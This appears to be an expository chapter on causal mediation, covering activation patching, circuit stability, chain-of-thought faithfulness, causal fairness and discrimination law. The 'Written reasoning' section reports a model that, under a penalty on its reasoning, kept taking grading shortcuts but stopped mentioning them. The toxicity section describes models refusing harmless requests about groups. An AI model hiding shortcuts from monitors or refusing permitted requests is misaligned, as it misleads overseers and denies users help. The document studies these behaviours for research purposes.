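Evidence also suggests that only a few neurons matter at any one time. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each word to a few of its many specialised MLPs, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations in the selected experts raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 percent.

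The reply *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports how many neurons each of 23 models needs per word or word fragment to keep its loss from rising more than 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Individual neurons in the larger model could still be easy to interpret, but a causal graph with hundreds of thousands of active nodes is not a usable explanation. Researchers would still have to find the few nodes that matter for a particular behaviour.

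Some of the disagreement may come from using "neuron" for different things. Vig and colleagues mean single coordinates of a layer's output, while Tigges and colleagues mean the hidden units inside an MLP. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, partly because the residual stream has a greater need for compression. If this is right, an MLP neuron may be a good unit to patch even where a coordinate of the residual stream is not.

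### Toxicity or something that accompanies it

Even a well-chosen unit can be hard to label. Mueller and colleagues ask whether a model refuses a request because of an underlying concept of toxicity or because of something superficial that accompanies toxicity, such as the mention of a demographic group. A model that relies on the concept of toxicity is more likely to behave well on new requests. One that relies on the mention of a group will refuse harmless questions about that group and may comply with abuse aimed at anyone else.

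Patching cannot show whether a component carries toxicity or the mention of a group if every toxic prompt in the experiment mentions a group and no harmless prompt does. Suppose the base prompt asks for a book about gardening, which the model answers, and the source prompt asks for an insult about an ethnic group, which it refuses. Copying a component's activation from the source to the base makes the model refuse the gardening request. The component is therefore a mediator, but the result would be the same whichever of the two it carries.

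The experiment needs sources that have one feature but not the other. The table shows what patching each source into the gardening request would do if the component carried only one of the two features and were enough to trigger a refusal.

| Source | If the component carries toxicity | If it carries the mention of a group |
|---|---|---|
| An insult about an ethnic group | Refusal | Refusal |
| An insult about a neighbour, with no group mentioned | Refusal | No change |
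| A history of Jewish cooking | No change | Refusal |

Real results will often be mixed. If the insult about a neighbour raises the probability of refusal by 40 percentage points and the cookery request raises it by 20, the component may transmit information about both toxicity and the mention of a group. Alternatively, it may transmit only the model's estimate of toxicity, which the model wrongly raises when a request mentions a group. These explanations are difficult to tell apart, but under either one the model is more likely to refuse harmless requests that mention a group.

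The test also rules out an alternative explanation only if the prompts vary the feature involved separately from toxicity. A request for an insult differs from a request for a recipe in its verb and its tone, and the component might respond to either. The experiment therefore needs many pairs with different wording, including toxic requests that are polite and harmless ones that contain swear words. Ravuru and Srivastava had the same difficulty when they removed words from text, since changing one feature of a sentence usually changes others.

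Such tests are needed even when neurons have good descriptions. Given the descriptions by Tigges and colleagues, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. But random text seldom contains insults or mentions ethnic groups, so if the passages that activate a neuron usually contain both, "toxic language" and "mentions of ethnic groups" could both score well as descriptions of it.

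The topic of a conversation can mislead researchers in a similar way. In *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*, Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) note that political conversations attract more toxic language, so a component that responds to politics may look responsible for toxicity. They recorded the activations of two language models completing prompts from a toxicity dataset and had GPT-4 label the answers. They then estimated how much of the effect passed through each MLP, with and without adjusting for topic. With the adjustment, the estimated effect was spread more evenly across the MLPs, especially in Bloomz.

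This result is preliminary. The topics were three clusters that an algorithm formed from the prompts, and in Bloomz their toxicity rates were fairly similar, at 8.7, 6.6 and 7.5 percent. Fotouhi and colleagues also estimated the effects from recorded runs instead of patching, which requires assuming, as studies of people do, that each activation is possible with any prompt. But a network's activations depend entirely on its prompt. They reduced the number of dimensions to ease this problem. They left testing the result by disabling the MLPs they identified to future work. Patching between two prompts on the same topic would be a simpler way to keep topic out of the comparison.

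### When a patch creates its own mediator

In the cases so far, the component has at least been part of the network's normal route from input to output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching a direction or subspace can change the output even when that direction or subspace is not part of the normal route. A small example shows how this happens.

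Suppose part of a layer has two activations, a and b. Activation a is −1 for the base and +1 for the source, so it encodes the feature perfectly, but no later part of the network uses it. The network adds b to its output, but b is 0 for every ordinary input. Neither is a mediator of the feature, because a has no effect on the output and b doesn't vary with the feature.

Now suppose a researcher patches the direction that gives a and b equal weight. The base activation (−1, 0) splits into (−0.5, −0.5) along this direction and (−0.5, 0.5) at right angles to it. The source activation (1, 0) has (0.5, 0.5) along the direction. Replacing the first of these parts with the source's gives

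(0.5, 0.5) + (−0.5, 0.5) = (0, 1).

The patch has set b to 1, so the output rises by 1. The direction looks like a mediator because it combines an activation that records the feature with one that can affect the output. Patching both activations completely would give (1, 0) and leave the output unchanged, which shows that calling the direction a mediator is a mistake. A search for the direction with the largest effect is prone to this mistake because it favors any combination that changes the output.

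Makelov and colleagues found such illusions in factual recall and in indirect object identification, where a model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They also showed a case where patching a subspace worked as intended, in a part of the network that earlier research had already connected to the task. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that some reasonable explanations would count as illusions under the same definition. Their reply makes the definition harder to use as an automatic filter, but the example above is still a reason to compare the effect of a direction with that of the whole component.

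Causal abstraction has a more general version of the problem. Whether a network counts as implementing an algorithm depends on the map that matches its activations to the algorithm's variables, and this map is usually linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if maps of any kind are allowed, any network can be matched to any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions.

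The reason is that a flexible enough map can carry out the algorithm itself. If every prompt produces different activations, the map can identify the prompt from them and look up the value that the algorithm's variable should have. After a swap, it can return activations that lead to the required output. Sutter and colleagues reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 percent on indirect object identification with language models that had random weights. These models could not do the task, so they cannot have been using the algorithm to do it.

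Researchers can avoid this result by restricting the map, for example to single neurons or linear directions. But they are then assuming that the network stores information in that form. If a linear map fails, the variable may be absent or the network may store it in a non-linear form. It helps to fit the map on one set of prompts, test it on quite different ones, and report how the same kind of map performs on an untrained network.

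### How much the answer varies

A mediator that matters for one pair of inputs may not matter for another. In an analysis first published in 2025, Méloux and colleagues measured this variation in the search for circuits, the sets of connected components that produce a particular behaviour. They computed the exact indirect effect of every connection in GPT-2 small for each input. The standard deviation of these effects across inputs was often close to half the mean.

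An average can still be useful with this much variation, since its standard error over 100 independent inputs would be about 5 percent. Some of the variation may also reflect real differences in how the model handles different inputs. But exact calculation is too slow for large models, so researchers often estimate the effects of patching from the network's gradients. With one common estimate, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Researchers then keep the connections with the highest scores, so a small change in a score can add or remove a connection.

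Méloux and colleagues repeatedly drew new samples from the same data and used each one to search for a circuit. They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections in both by the number in either. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap was 0.56. It was about 0.80 when they reworded the prompts instead of resampling the data.

The search settings also affected which circuit was found. In one task, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to name a year later than the one in the prompt. One choice of settings gave a circuit with 28 connections and another gave one with 10. The reported overlap of 0.086 means they shared only three. Each disagreed with the full model on about 20 percent of prompts, so neither was clearly better by this measure. The circuits for indirect object identification in the same model also varied, but they were already poor explanations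 because they disagreed with the full model on at least 69 percent of prompts.

Méloux and colleagues recommend drawing at least 100 new samples and reporting the average overlap between the resulting circuits, with 0.8 as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable. They also recommend changing the source inputs, because a component's effect depends on what replaces its activation. A researcher who finds a "toxicity circuit" should check whether it remains stable across new samples and different source inputs. A stable circuit could still carry a correlate of toxicity if every sample contains the same correlation.

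### Written reasoning as a mediator

Some mediators are much easier to read than activations. Many language models write out steps of reasoning before they answer, and each word they write becomes part of the input for the next. The written reasoning is therefore a possible mediator between the prompt and the answer. It may not show how the model reached the answer, because the model could have reached it first and then written reasons for it.

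Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, tested this with two kinds of intervention. In one, they kept the prompt but replaced the reasoning with a random chain of reasoning, to see whether accuracy fell. In the other, they kept the reasoning but added a remark to the prompt such as "I think the answer is w", where w was wrong. If only replacing the reasoning has an effect, they call the structure a causal chain, in which the prompt affects the answer through the reasoning. If only the added remark has an effect, they conclude that the reasoning mainly explains an answer the model was already likely to give.

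They compared GPT-4 with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes a long passage of "thinking", then a shorter set of steps and the answer. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and task | No intervention | Random steps | Random thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, addition | 99.8 | 99.4 | none to replace |
| GPT-4, multiplication | 81.6 | 4.0 | none to replace |
| DeepSeek-R1, addition | 99.6 | 27.8 | 99.4 |
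| DeepSeek-R1, multiplication | 99.0 | 65.2 | 98.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, competition mathematics | 96.2 | 85.8 | 95.6 |

GPT-4 needed its written steps for multiplication but not for addition. Adding a wrong suggestion to the prompt while keeping the steps unchanged lowered its addition accuracy from 99.8 to 82.6 percent. DeepSeek-R1 fitted the causal chain in five of six tasks. Fu and colleagues attribute the improvement to reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Models trained instead to imitate the output of larger reasoning models did not show this improvement.

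The last column shows only the direct effect of the long passage of thinking on the answer, because Fu and colleagues held the later steps fixed when they replaced the thinking. The thinking could still have determined the answer indirectly, by determining those steps, so the result doesn't show that the thinking is useless. Measuring the indirect effect would require letting the model write new steps after reading the random thinking.

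A causal chain may not always be the better structure. When given random reasoning steps, GPT-4 still added correctly, while DeepSeek-R1 got most of the sums wrong. A model that ignores irrelevant reasoning and works out the sum again is more reliable in this situation, even though its written steps explain less. Random reasoning is also an unusual input, much like a patched activation that no real text would produce. Changing one intermediate result would be a more precise test. For example, changing a sum in the steps from 9 to 10 should increase the final answer by 1 if the model uses that sum.

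Even when the reasoning does carry an effect, it may not disclose the cause. Suppose a user suggests a wrong answer, and the model writes a plausible argument for it without mentioning the suggestion, then gives that answer because of the argument. The suggestion works through the reasoning, but someone who read only the reasoning would not learn why the model had argued for that answer. Patching can reveal the influence. A researcher would copy the argument into a conversation without the suggestion and check whether the model still gives the wrong answer.

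Developers who read a model's reasoning to check for shortcuts rely on the model to disclose them. A shortcut satisfies a task's grading without doing what the task intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A model can reduce such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

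Before the penalty, someone who looked for shortcuts in the reasoning would have missed about one in nine. Afterwards they would have missed more than one in three, even though the model would have appeared much improved. Mentioning a shortcut had been a useful proxy for taking one, and training against the mentions weakened that connection. Dragan and Popa cite this as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

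## Zip code and the dispute over which mediators are acceptable

Finding a mediator, in a network or in society, does not settle whether a decision should depend on it. The standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020, *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*). Within departments, however, women did about as well as men, and sometimes slightly better. Women were more likely than men to apply to departments with many applicants for each place.

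Two hypothetical departments can produce these figures. One admits 60 percent of its applicants and the other 20 percent, regardless of gender. If 60 percent of men but only 37.5 percent of women apply to the first, and everyone else applies to the second, the university admits 44 percent of men and 35 percent of women.

Department choice is a mediator here, so adjusting for it removes part of gender's total effect on admission. Pearl's analysis treats only the remaining direct effect as discrimination, which is right only if the path through department is acceptable. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) accept the path if applicants control their choice of course, arguing that free will then overrides any cultural influence on that choice. In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa and Gillam (2018) also say that the effect through department is not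 unfair. A critic could reply that schools steer girls away from some subjects, or that the university decides how many places each department has.

### A sceptical and a benevolent view

Kilbertus and colleagues turn this disagreement into two definitions. They call a variable resolving if the protected attribute influences it in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. A score shows unresolved discrimination if a path of arrows leads from the protected attribute to the score without passing through a resolving variable. At Berkeley, if department choice is resolving, the path from gender through department to admission is acceptable, but a direct arrow from gender to admission is not. They call this approach the sceptical view because it treats every path as suspect unless a resolving variable justifies it.

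If no variable is resolving, there must be no path from the protected attribute to the score, which is a causal counterpart of the statistical criterion demographic parity. If the true outcome is the only resolving variable, the requirement is a causal counterpart of equalized odds, a statistical criterion under which the score must be independent of the protected attribute among people with the same outcome.

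The benevolent view starts from the opposite presumption and allows every path except those through a variable that someone has labelled a proxy. A score with such a path shows potential proxy discrimination. The word "potential" is there because a proxy's effects along several paths may cancel. To show no actual proxy discrimination, the score R must have the same distribution whatever value we give the proxy P:

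P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)) for all p and p′.

The two views give different answers only about variables that nobody has labelled.

| Label on a mediator that the score uses | Sceptical view | Benevolent view |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| None | Objectionable | Acceptable |
| Proxy | Objectionable | Objectionable |

In effect, the two views differ in who has to make the argument. The sceptical view would require a lender using 500 features to justify each one that race affects, whereas the benevolent view would require the lender's critics to find the ones to prohibit. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (Kilbertus, 2021) describes the two views as complementary.

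### Why the joint distribution cannot decide

Statistical criteria can miss a causal influence. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, imagine a system that fires 5.8 percent of teachers whose classes started the year at a low level and the same share of those whose classes started at a high level. The rates match only because school location affects both the level of the class and the firing decision. The system would fire 13 percent of teachers if every class started at a low level and 4.4 percent if every class started at a high level. In this example, anyone who knows the causal graph can detect the problem from the recorded data by adjusting for location.

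Kilbertus and colleagues prove a more general limit. Even if we have decided which variables are resolving, no criterion based only on the joint distribution of the protected attribute, features, outcome and score can always determine whether the most accurate score shows unresolved discrimination. The same holds for the most accurate score that satisfies equalized odds.

The proof constructs two worlds with identical data. Let the protected attribute A and the outcome Y each be −1 or 1, and let X₁ and X₂ be two features.

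- In one world, A affects X₁, and X₁ alone affects Y. The other feature is X₂ := X₁ − A.
- In the other world, A affects Y directly, and Y affects X₂ := Y + noise. The other feature is X₁ := A + X₂.

The probabilities can be chosen so that A, Y, X₁ and X₂ have the same joint distribution in both worlds. In both, for example, Y is 1 for 88 percent of people with A = 1 and for 12 percent of the others. The most accurate score also equals X₁ in both. But in the world where X₁ causes the outcome, the score depends on X₁ alone, so there is no unresolved discrimination if X₁ is resolving. In the other world, the score depends on A and X₂, so A has a direct path to it. An auditor with only the data would have to reach the same verdict on both scores.

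Unlike the chain and the fork, these two graphs imply different independences, so data could normally distinguish them. Here the data cannot, because some influences cancel exactly. For instance, in the world where X₁ causes Y, subtracting A from X₁ happens to leave a feature that is independent of A among people with the same outcome. Researchers often assume that such coincidences do not occur, an assumption called faithfulness. Kilbertus and colleagues argue that they arise naturally when people design predictors. A developer may deliberately choose weights that make two influences cancel.

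The theorem therefore does not rule out data helping in particular cases, especially when combined with knowledge of the graph. But it takes as given which variables are labeled resolving, so even complete knowledge of the graph would not determine those labels.

### Cancelling a proxy's influence

Kilbertus and colleagues show how to cancel a proxy's influence when all the relationships are linear. Suppose the protected attribute A affects both a proxy P and another feature X, and the proxy also affects X:

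- P := α_P·A + noise
- X := α_X·A + β·P + noise
- score := λ_P·P + λ_X·X

To find the proxy's total influence on the score, set P to a fixed value p and substitute the line for X into the score:

score = (λ_P + β·λ_X)·p + λ_X·(α_X·A + noise).

The proxy's influence is zero when the first bracket is zero, which happens when λ_P = −β·λ_X. For example, if β = 0.5 and λ_X = 2, raising P by 1 raises X by 0.5, which adds 1 point to the score. A weight of λ_P = −1 on the proxy subtracts that point.

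With the proxy left out instead, the score would still rise by 1 point through X. A developer has to record the proxy to remove its influence. Omitting it is enough only when it affects none of the other features.

The protected attribute still affects the score through X. If A is 0 or 1 and α_X is 3, the repaired score is 6 points higher on average for people with A = 1. This is acceptable on the benevolent view, since the remaining path does not go through P, but on the sceptical view it is unresolved discrimination unless X is a resolving variable.

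The repair also requires the causal value of β, and a regression of X on P may give a different number because A affects both. Suppose the two groups are equally large, α_P is 1 and the noise in P has a variance of 0.75. The regression slope is then 1.25, while β is 0.5. A developer who used the slope would set λ_P to −2.5, and raising P by 1 would then lower the score by 1.5 points. Including A in the regression would give the correct value in this example, but not if P and X also had an unrecorded common cause.

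The corresponding repair on the sceptical view requires the protected attribute as an input. Suppose the variable in P's position is resolving, so only the direct influence of A on X is objectionable. Adding A to the score with a weight of −α_X·λ_X, here −6, cancels that influence and keeps the rest. A developer without data on A cannot do this. Dropping X would remove the objectionable influence, but also the acceptable influence that reaches X through the resolving variable.

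### Three ways to treat zip code

The first lender from the running example uses the formula 40 + 10 × neighbourhood + 3 × income, and its average scores differ by 18 points between racial groups. On the sceptical view, the whole gap is acceptable if both neighbourhood and income are resolving. If only income is resolving, the 6 points that come through neighbourhood are unresolved discrimination.

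If neighbourhood is a proxy, the score shows proxy discrimination, because moving an applicant to a better-off area adds 10 points. Neighbourhood does not affect income in this model, so the lender can comply by dropping it. The remaining gap of at least 12 points is acceptable on the benevolent view. The cases differ only in their labels and share the same data, graph and original formula.

One reason to call zip code resolving is that it affects repayment. When a large employer closes, people nearby may lose their jobs or their customers, whatever their race. The lender did not cause the closure, but if it ignores it, it will approve some loans that borrowers cannot repay, and default harms the borrowers too. Some legal systems also recognize a defence of business necessity. The case for calling zip code resolving is weaker when the lender's records omit other causes of repayment. At the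 second lender, which has no income data, a third of the weight on neighbourhood does not reflect local conditions.

The argument for calling zip code a proxy starts with how people came to live where they do. Kusner and colleagues could defend department choice as something under an applicant's control, but this defence is less convincing for an address in a segregated city. Using zip code also means judging applicants partly by their neighbours, and it can reproduce a racial boundary even if nobody intended one. Kilbertus cites Amazon's free same-day delivery, which at its launch excluded predominantly Black zip codes in some cities. If many lenders avoid a district, its businesses may also struggle to borrow, which lowers repayment there and seems to justify the lenders' caution.

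A lender could instead split zip code into parts and label each one separately. It might treat local job losses as a resolving variable and the area's racial composition as a proxy. This lets people argue about specific reasons, and lets an area's score improve when its job market does.

Splitting works only if the lender accounts for the correlation between the parts. Suppose each job lost per 100 workers lowers repayment by 2 points. Suppose also that repayment would be 5 points lower in an entirely Black area than in one with no Black residents, because other firms avoid Black areas. If areas with one more lost job per 100 workers also have a Black share that is 10 percentage points higher on average, a model that includes only job losses will give each job lost per 100 workers a weight of −2.5. One-fifth of that weight reflects racial composition. The lender can avoid this by fitting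 a model with both variables and then scoring every applicant as though their area had the same racial composition, which leaves a weight of −2 on job losses.

Even then, someone may ask why the jobs disappeared. Kusner and colleagues discuss a similar problem in which race affects loan default through employment, and employment depends both on a person's qualifications and on whether the employer is prejudiced. In that case, unemployment does cause default, but some people are unemployed because of their race. After zip code is split into parts, people can still dispute which parts are acceptable, and some parts may need to be split again.

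Whether a mediator is acceptable also depends on the decision. In Kusner and colleagues' example of a city that predicts crime from arrest records, some neighbourhoods have more arrests because they have more police. Someone who accepts zip code in lending because of local job losses could reject it for predicting crime. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, make the same point about a physical fitness test that affects men's and women's chances differently. The test may be appropriate for hiring construction workers but not accountants. *Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (2018), which builds on their approach, expects policymakers, legal experts, bioethicists or the public to help choose which paths to restrict.

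### Counterfactual and path-specific fairness

Labelling variables is a simplification. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller treatment would judge every path to the score, but they consider this tedious in practice. Other definitions either reject all paths from the protected attribute or require someone to decide which ones are acceptable.

Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues introduced, rejects them all. A person's score should have the same distribution as it would have had if that person had belonged to another group. If R(a) is the score a person would get in group a, and X stands for the person's other recorded features, the condition is

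P(R(a) = r | X = x, A = a) = P(R(a′) = r | X = x, A = a)

for every score r and every other group a′. A score meets this condition if it depends only on things that the protected attribute does not affect.

Leaving the protected attribute out of the inputs does not guarantee a fair score, and may even make it less fair. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that observes whether drivers prefer red cars. Aggressive drivers prefer them and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer them, but are no more aggressive than anyone else. Suppose the preference for red cars is A + U, where A is 1 for members of that group and 0 for other drivers, U is aggressiveness, and expected claims equal U. An insurer that uses only this preference will overcharge the group, while one that also knows race can subtract A and charge each driver according to U.

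Under Chiappa and Gillam's definition of path-specific fairness, a decision is fair to someone if it would have been the same had the protected attribute been different along only the unfair paths. Suppose a Black applicant at the first lender lives in a poorer neighbourhood and earns $70,000. That is $10,000 above the average for Black applicants in the model, so the same person would have earned $110,000 as a white applicant. If the draw that matched neighbourhood to race stayed the same, that person would also have lived in a better-off area. The table uses white applicants as the baseline.

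| Paths from race regarded as unfair | Neighbourhood used | Income used | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Poorer | $70,000 | 61 |
| Through neighbourhood | Better-off | $70,000 | 71 |
| Through income | Poorer | $110,000 | 73 |
| Both | Better-off | $110,000 | 83 |

The last row satisfies counterfactual fairness. As *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) notes, the two definitions coincide when the unfair paths include every path from the protected attribute to the decision. But the 83 is a poor forecast, since under the model, this applicant's expected repayment is 61 percent. Kusner and colleagues accept this consequence. They argue that if people default partly because they are punished for things outside their control, a lender should not base its decisions on predicted default alone.

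Some methods apply a default rule instead of requiring a judgment about each path. *SPARC* (2024) treats the direct path from the protected attribute as explicit discrimination, while influences through other variables may be legitimate. For zip code, this default would favour the lender, because a score that does not take race as an input has no direct path from race and would pass however heavily it relied on zip code.

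Developers also disagree about how to remove an unfair path once they have chosen it. Nabi and Shpitser define discrimination as the effect along the unfair paths. They look for the distribution closest to the real data that keeps this effect within chosen limits, and they call this distribution a "fair world". Real applicants come from the unfair world, so the method averages over some of their recorded features instead of using the actual values.

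Chiappa and Gillam object that this discards information about the individual. They make a similar objection to the linear repair above, which removes everything the proxy contributes, including the part unrelated to the protected attribute. They propose correcting the feature and then using it. If the path through income is unfair, the lender adds $40,000 to each Black applicant's income, so that someone who earns more than other Black applicants still gets a higher score. Chiappa's 2019 version extends the correction to complex nonlinear models.

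Knowing the causal graph is not enough to correct each person's features. In the original model, a separate random draw decides whether a person lives in the kind of area typical for their race, so a Black applicant in a better-off area would have lived in a poorer one if white. Suppose instead that everyone has a level of housing advantage, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that white people live in better-off areas if their level is above 0.2 and Black people if theirs is above 0.8. The same applicant would then have lived in a better-off area if white. Both models produce the same data, and even an experiment that assigned race at random would not distinguish them.

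But the two versions imply different corrections for the path through neighbourhood. In the new version, the applicant in the table would have had only a 75 percent chance of living in a better-off area if white, so the expected score is 68.5 instead of 71. The new version makes no correction for a Black applicant already in a better-off area, whereas the original subtracts 10 points. The average correction for Black applicants is 6 points in both. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that structural equations are generally unfalsifiable in this way and recommend treating them as provisional.

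If the aim is to remove the path's effect on repayment itself, missing variables can make it impossible to determine even the group average. Family wealth, for example, may affect both where people live and how much they repay. Nabi and Shpitser criticize an earlier method for "redefining success" because it deletes arrows from the graph until the effect can be calculated. They suggest recording the missing variable, limiting the effect of a larger set of paths if all the effects have the same sign, or calculating bounds on the effect.

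Experiments suggest that these methods reduce accuracy somewhat. Kusner and colleagues predicted first-year grades for 21,790 law students. The typical error was 0.873 with all features, 0.894 without race and sex, and 0.918 and 0.929 for two counterfactually fair models. The researchers believe that race and sex bias the grades too. If so, some of the lost accuracy comes from no longer predicting that bias.

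Nabi and Shpitser predicted reoffending among defendants in Broward County, Florida. Their unconstrained model was 67.8 percent accurate. In that model, changing race from white to Black while holding prior convictions fixed multiplied the predicted odds of reoffending by 1.3. Limiting this factor to between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy to 66.4 percent, while dropping race from the model reduced it to 64.0 percent. For illustration, they assumed that using prior convictions was fair. If Black defendants have more convictions partly because of heavier policing, the constraint does not remove the effect of that policing on the predictions.

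### Whether race is a separate cause

These methods all treat race or sex as a variable that one could change while leaving the rest of the graph intact. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this is a mistake because many supposed effects of race or sex are constitutive, meaning that they are part of what makes race or sex the social category it is.

Their main analogy is religion. Someone might draw arrows from "Catholic" to belief in the resurrection, acceptance of papal infallibility and attendance at Sunday Mass. In a causal graph, each arrow should represent a mechanism that one could change without affecting the others, the property earlier called autonomy. So one should be able to replace Sunday Mass with a Saturday service at a temple for all Catholics without changing what "Catholic" means or any of its other effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann find this implausible because these beliefs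 and practices are what Catholicism consists of. An individual Catholic can skip Mass, but that does not change how Mass and Catholicism are related in society.

They apply the same reasoning to Berkeley, arguing that part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society is that people associate mathematics with men and encourage men to study it. If men and women applied to mathematics departments at equal rates, sex would have a different social meaning, so we may learn little about discrimination in our world from the effect of sex in that imagined one.

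An admissions officer who rejects people for having attached earlobes is being irrational, and perhaps unkind, but is not discriminating in the sense that concerns the law. It would be discrimination in that sense if society also steered people with attached earlobes towards certain subjects and careers. The direct effect is therefore morally significant because of the indirect effects that a causal analysis sets aside.

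Applied to zip code, this argument challenges the assumption that race and segregation are separate. If living in segregated, poorer areas is part of what it is to be Black in the United States, a lender that marks down those areas may be acting on race itself rather than on a proxy for it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not conclude that every such practice is wrong, since that conclusion would also require a moral theory. They propose diagrams of what constitutes a group, to show what people are arguing about. *Racial categories in machine learning* (2018) makes a related criticism of fairness research, that even a "fair" use of racial classifications reifies them.

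Kusner and colleagues had already defended treating race as a cause. They regard an intervention on race as shorthand for many specific interventions, each of which may be possible even if doing all of them together is not. They consider it counterproductive to deny that race can be a cause, because plausible causal chains from race to people's outcomes allow us to say that unfairness is real. Pearl generally answers doubts about such interventions by saying that we can reason about a change without being able to carry it out. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the difficulty is conceptual. A water molecule that loses a hydrogen ion becomes a hydroxide ion, and there is no reason to expect it to behave like water.

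A more modest reply is to intervene on perceived race, for example by putting different names on otherwise identical job applications and comparing how employers respond. Kusner and colleagues describe this as intervening on one aspect of race, and Kilbertus and colleagues likewise prefer interventions on names, visual features or language to interventions on race. Changing a name is a well-defined intervention, whatever race is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann extend their criticism to most interpretations of such experiments, but they are disputing what the employers' responses mean, and the experiment still shows that the name affected those responses.

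Perceived race does not help much with zip code, however. Neither lender in the running example takes race or names as an input, so changing an applicant's perceived race would not change the score. An auditor can still change the zip code on the form, and the result does not depend on any theory of race.

Much of the arithmetic about the racial gap also holds even if the objection is right. Splitting the first lender's 18-point gap into 12 points from income and 6 from neighbourhood requires only the lender's formula and the applicants' circumstances. Nobody has to imagine changing a person's race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann could accept both numbers and still deny that the 12 points are about income rather than race.

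## How discrimination law treats proxies and mediators

Courts have to rule on zip codes and other neutral-looking criteria without first settling what race is. US law offers two main ways to challenge a decision as discriminatory. In a disparate treatment claim, someone alleges that a lender or employer treated them worse because of a protected attribute. In a disparate impact claim, someone alleges that a practice that applies to everyone, such as a minimum income for a loan, disadvantages one group without adequate justification.

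### What each claim has to show

Disparate treatment covers a lender that enters race into its model and one that picks zip code to exclude Black applicants. Knowing that zip code will have that effect is not enough, as *Feeney* established. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court described the usual causal test as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. On a loan form, this means changing the race entry and keeping every other entry the same, which measures a direct effect. Neither lender in the running example records race, so an applicant would have to show that someone chose the inputs for their racial effect.

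The Supreme Court accepted a disparate impact claim in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded more Black than white workers, and the company had not shown that they measured ability to do the work. In 1991 Congress wrote this kind of claim into Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination. It has three steps:

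1. **Disparity.** The plaintiff identifies a practice and shows that it causes a gap between groups.
2. **Business necessity.** The defendant shows that the practice serves a legitimate need.
3. **Less discriminatory alternative.** The plaintiff can still win by showing that another practice would meet the need with a smaller gap.

| Claim or step | Main question | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
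| Disparate treatment | Did the protected attribute, or a wish to favour or exclude a group, change the decision? | Whether neutral features carry the effects of past discrimination |
| Disparity | Does this practice create or widen the gap in decisions? | Why the groups differ on the feature |
| Business necessity | Does the practice serve the need, for example by predicting repayment? | Whether the feature causes repayment |
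| Less discriminatory alternative | Would a different practice narrow the gap and still meet the need? | Which causal paths produce the remaining gap |

The disparity step concerns the effect of a policy, so the plaintiff does not have to imagine changing anyone's race. This makes it less vulnerable to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection than counterfactual fairness is. But a court still has to choose what to compare the policy with. At the second lender, for example, removing taste in music narrows the racial gap more if the model stays fixed than if the lender retrains it. Title VII lets a plaintiff treat a whole decision process as one practice when its elements cannot be separated, a rule that may suit learned models.

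A predictive relationship is often enough to satisfy the business necessity step. The official commentary on federal credit rules used to give the example of a minimum income for an overdraft. The requirement might reject more women and minority applicants, but it would probably be lawful if income had a demonstrable relationship with creditworthiness. The effect is similar to treating income as a resolving variable, but the justification is that income predicts creditworthiness, not that the income gap is fair.

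A feature that does not cause repayment could also survive an impact claim, depending on how much accuracy the lender needs. Taste in music, the clearest proxy in the example, predicts repayment at the second lender. Recording income instead would make the model more accurate but widen the racial gap. Dropping taste and retraining would narrow the gap, but the model would explain about 8 percent less of the variation in repayment.

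### Two equally accurate models

The choice is easier when the alternative is just as accurate. In *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, Fagan (2025) compares two algorithms that predict repayment equally well, only one of which uses zip code. He considers the one without zip code a more equitable way to achieve the same result.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that living in a better-off zip code raises repayment by 10 points, and so does having held a job for several years. Half of applicants have each advantage. As before, 80 percent of white applicants and 20 percent of Black applicants live in better-off areas, but time in a job is unrelated to race or area. Each feature accounts for a quarter of the variation in repayment.

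| Model uses | Variation in repayment explained | Racial gap in average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Zip code only | 25% | 6 points |
| Time in job only | 25% | 0 points |
| Both | 50% | 6 points |

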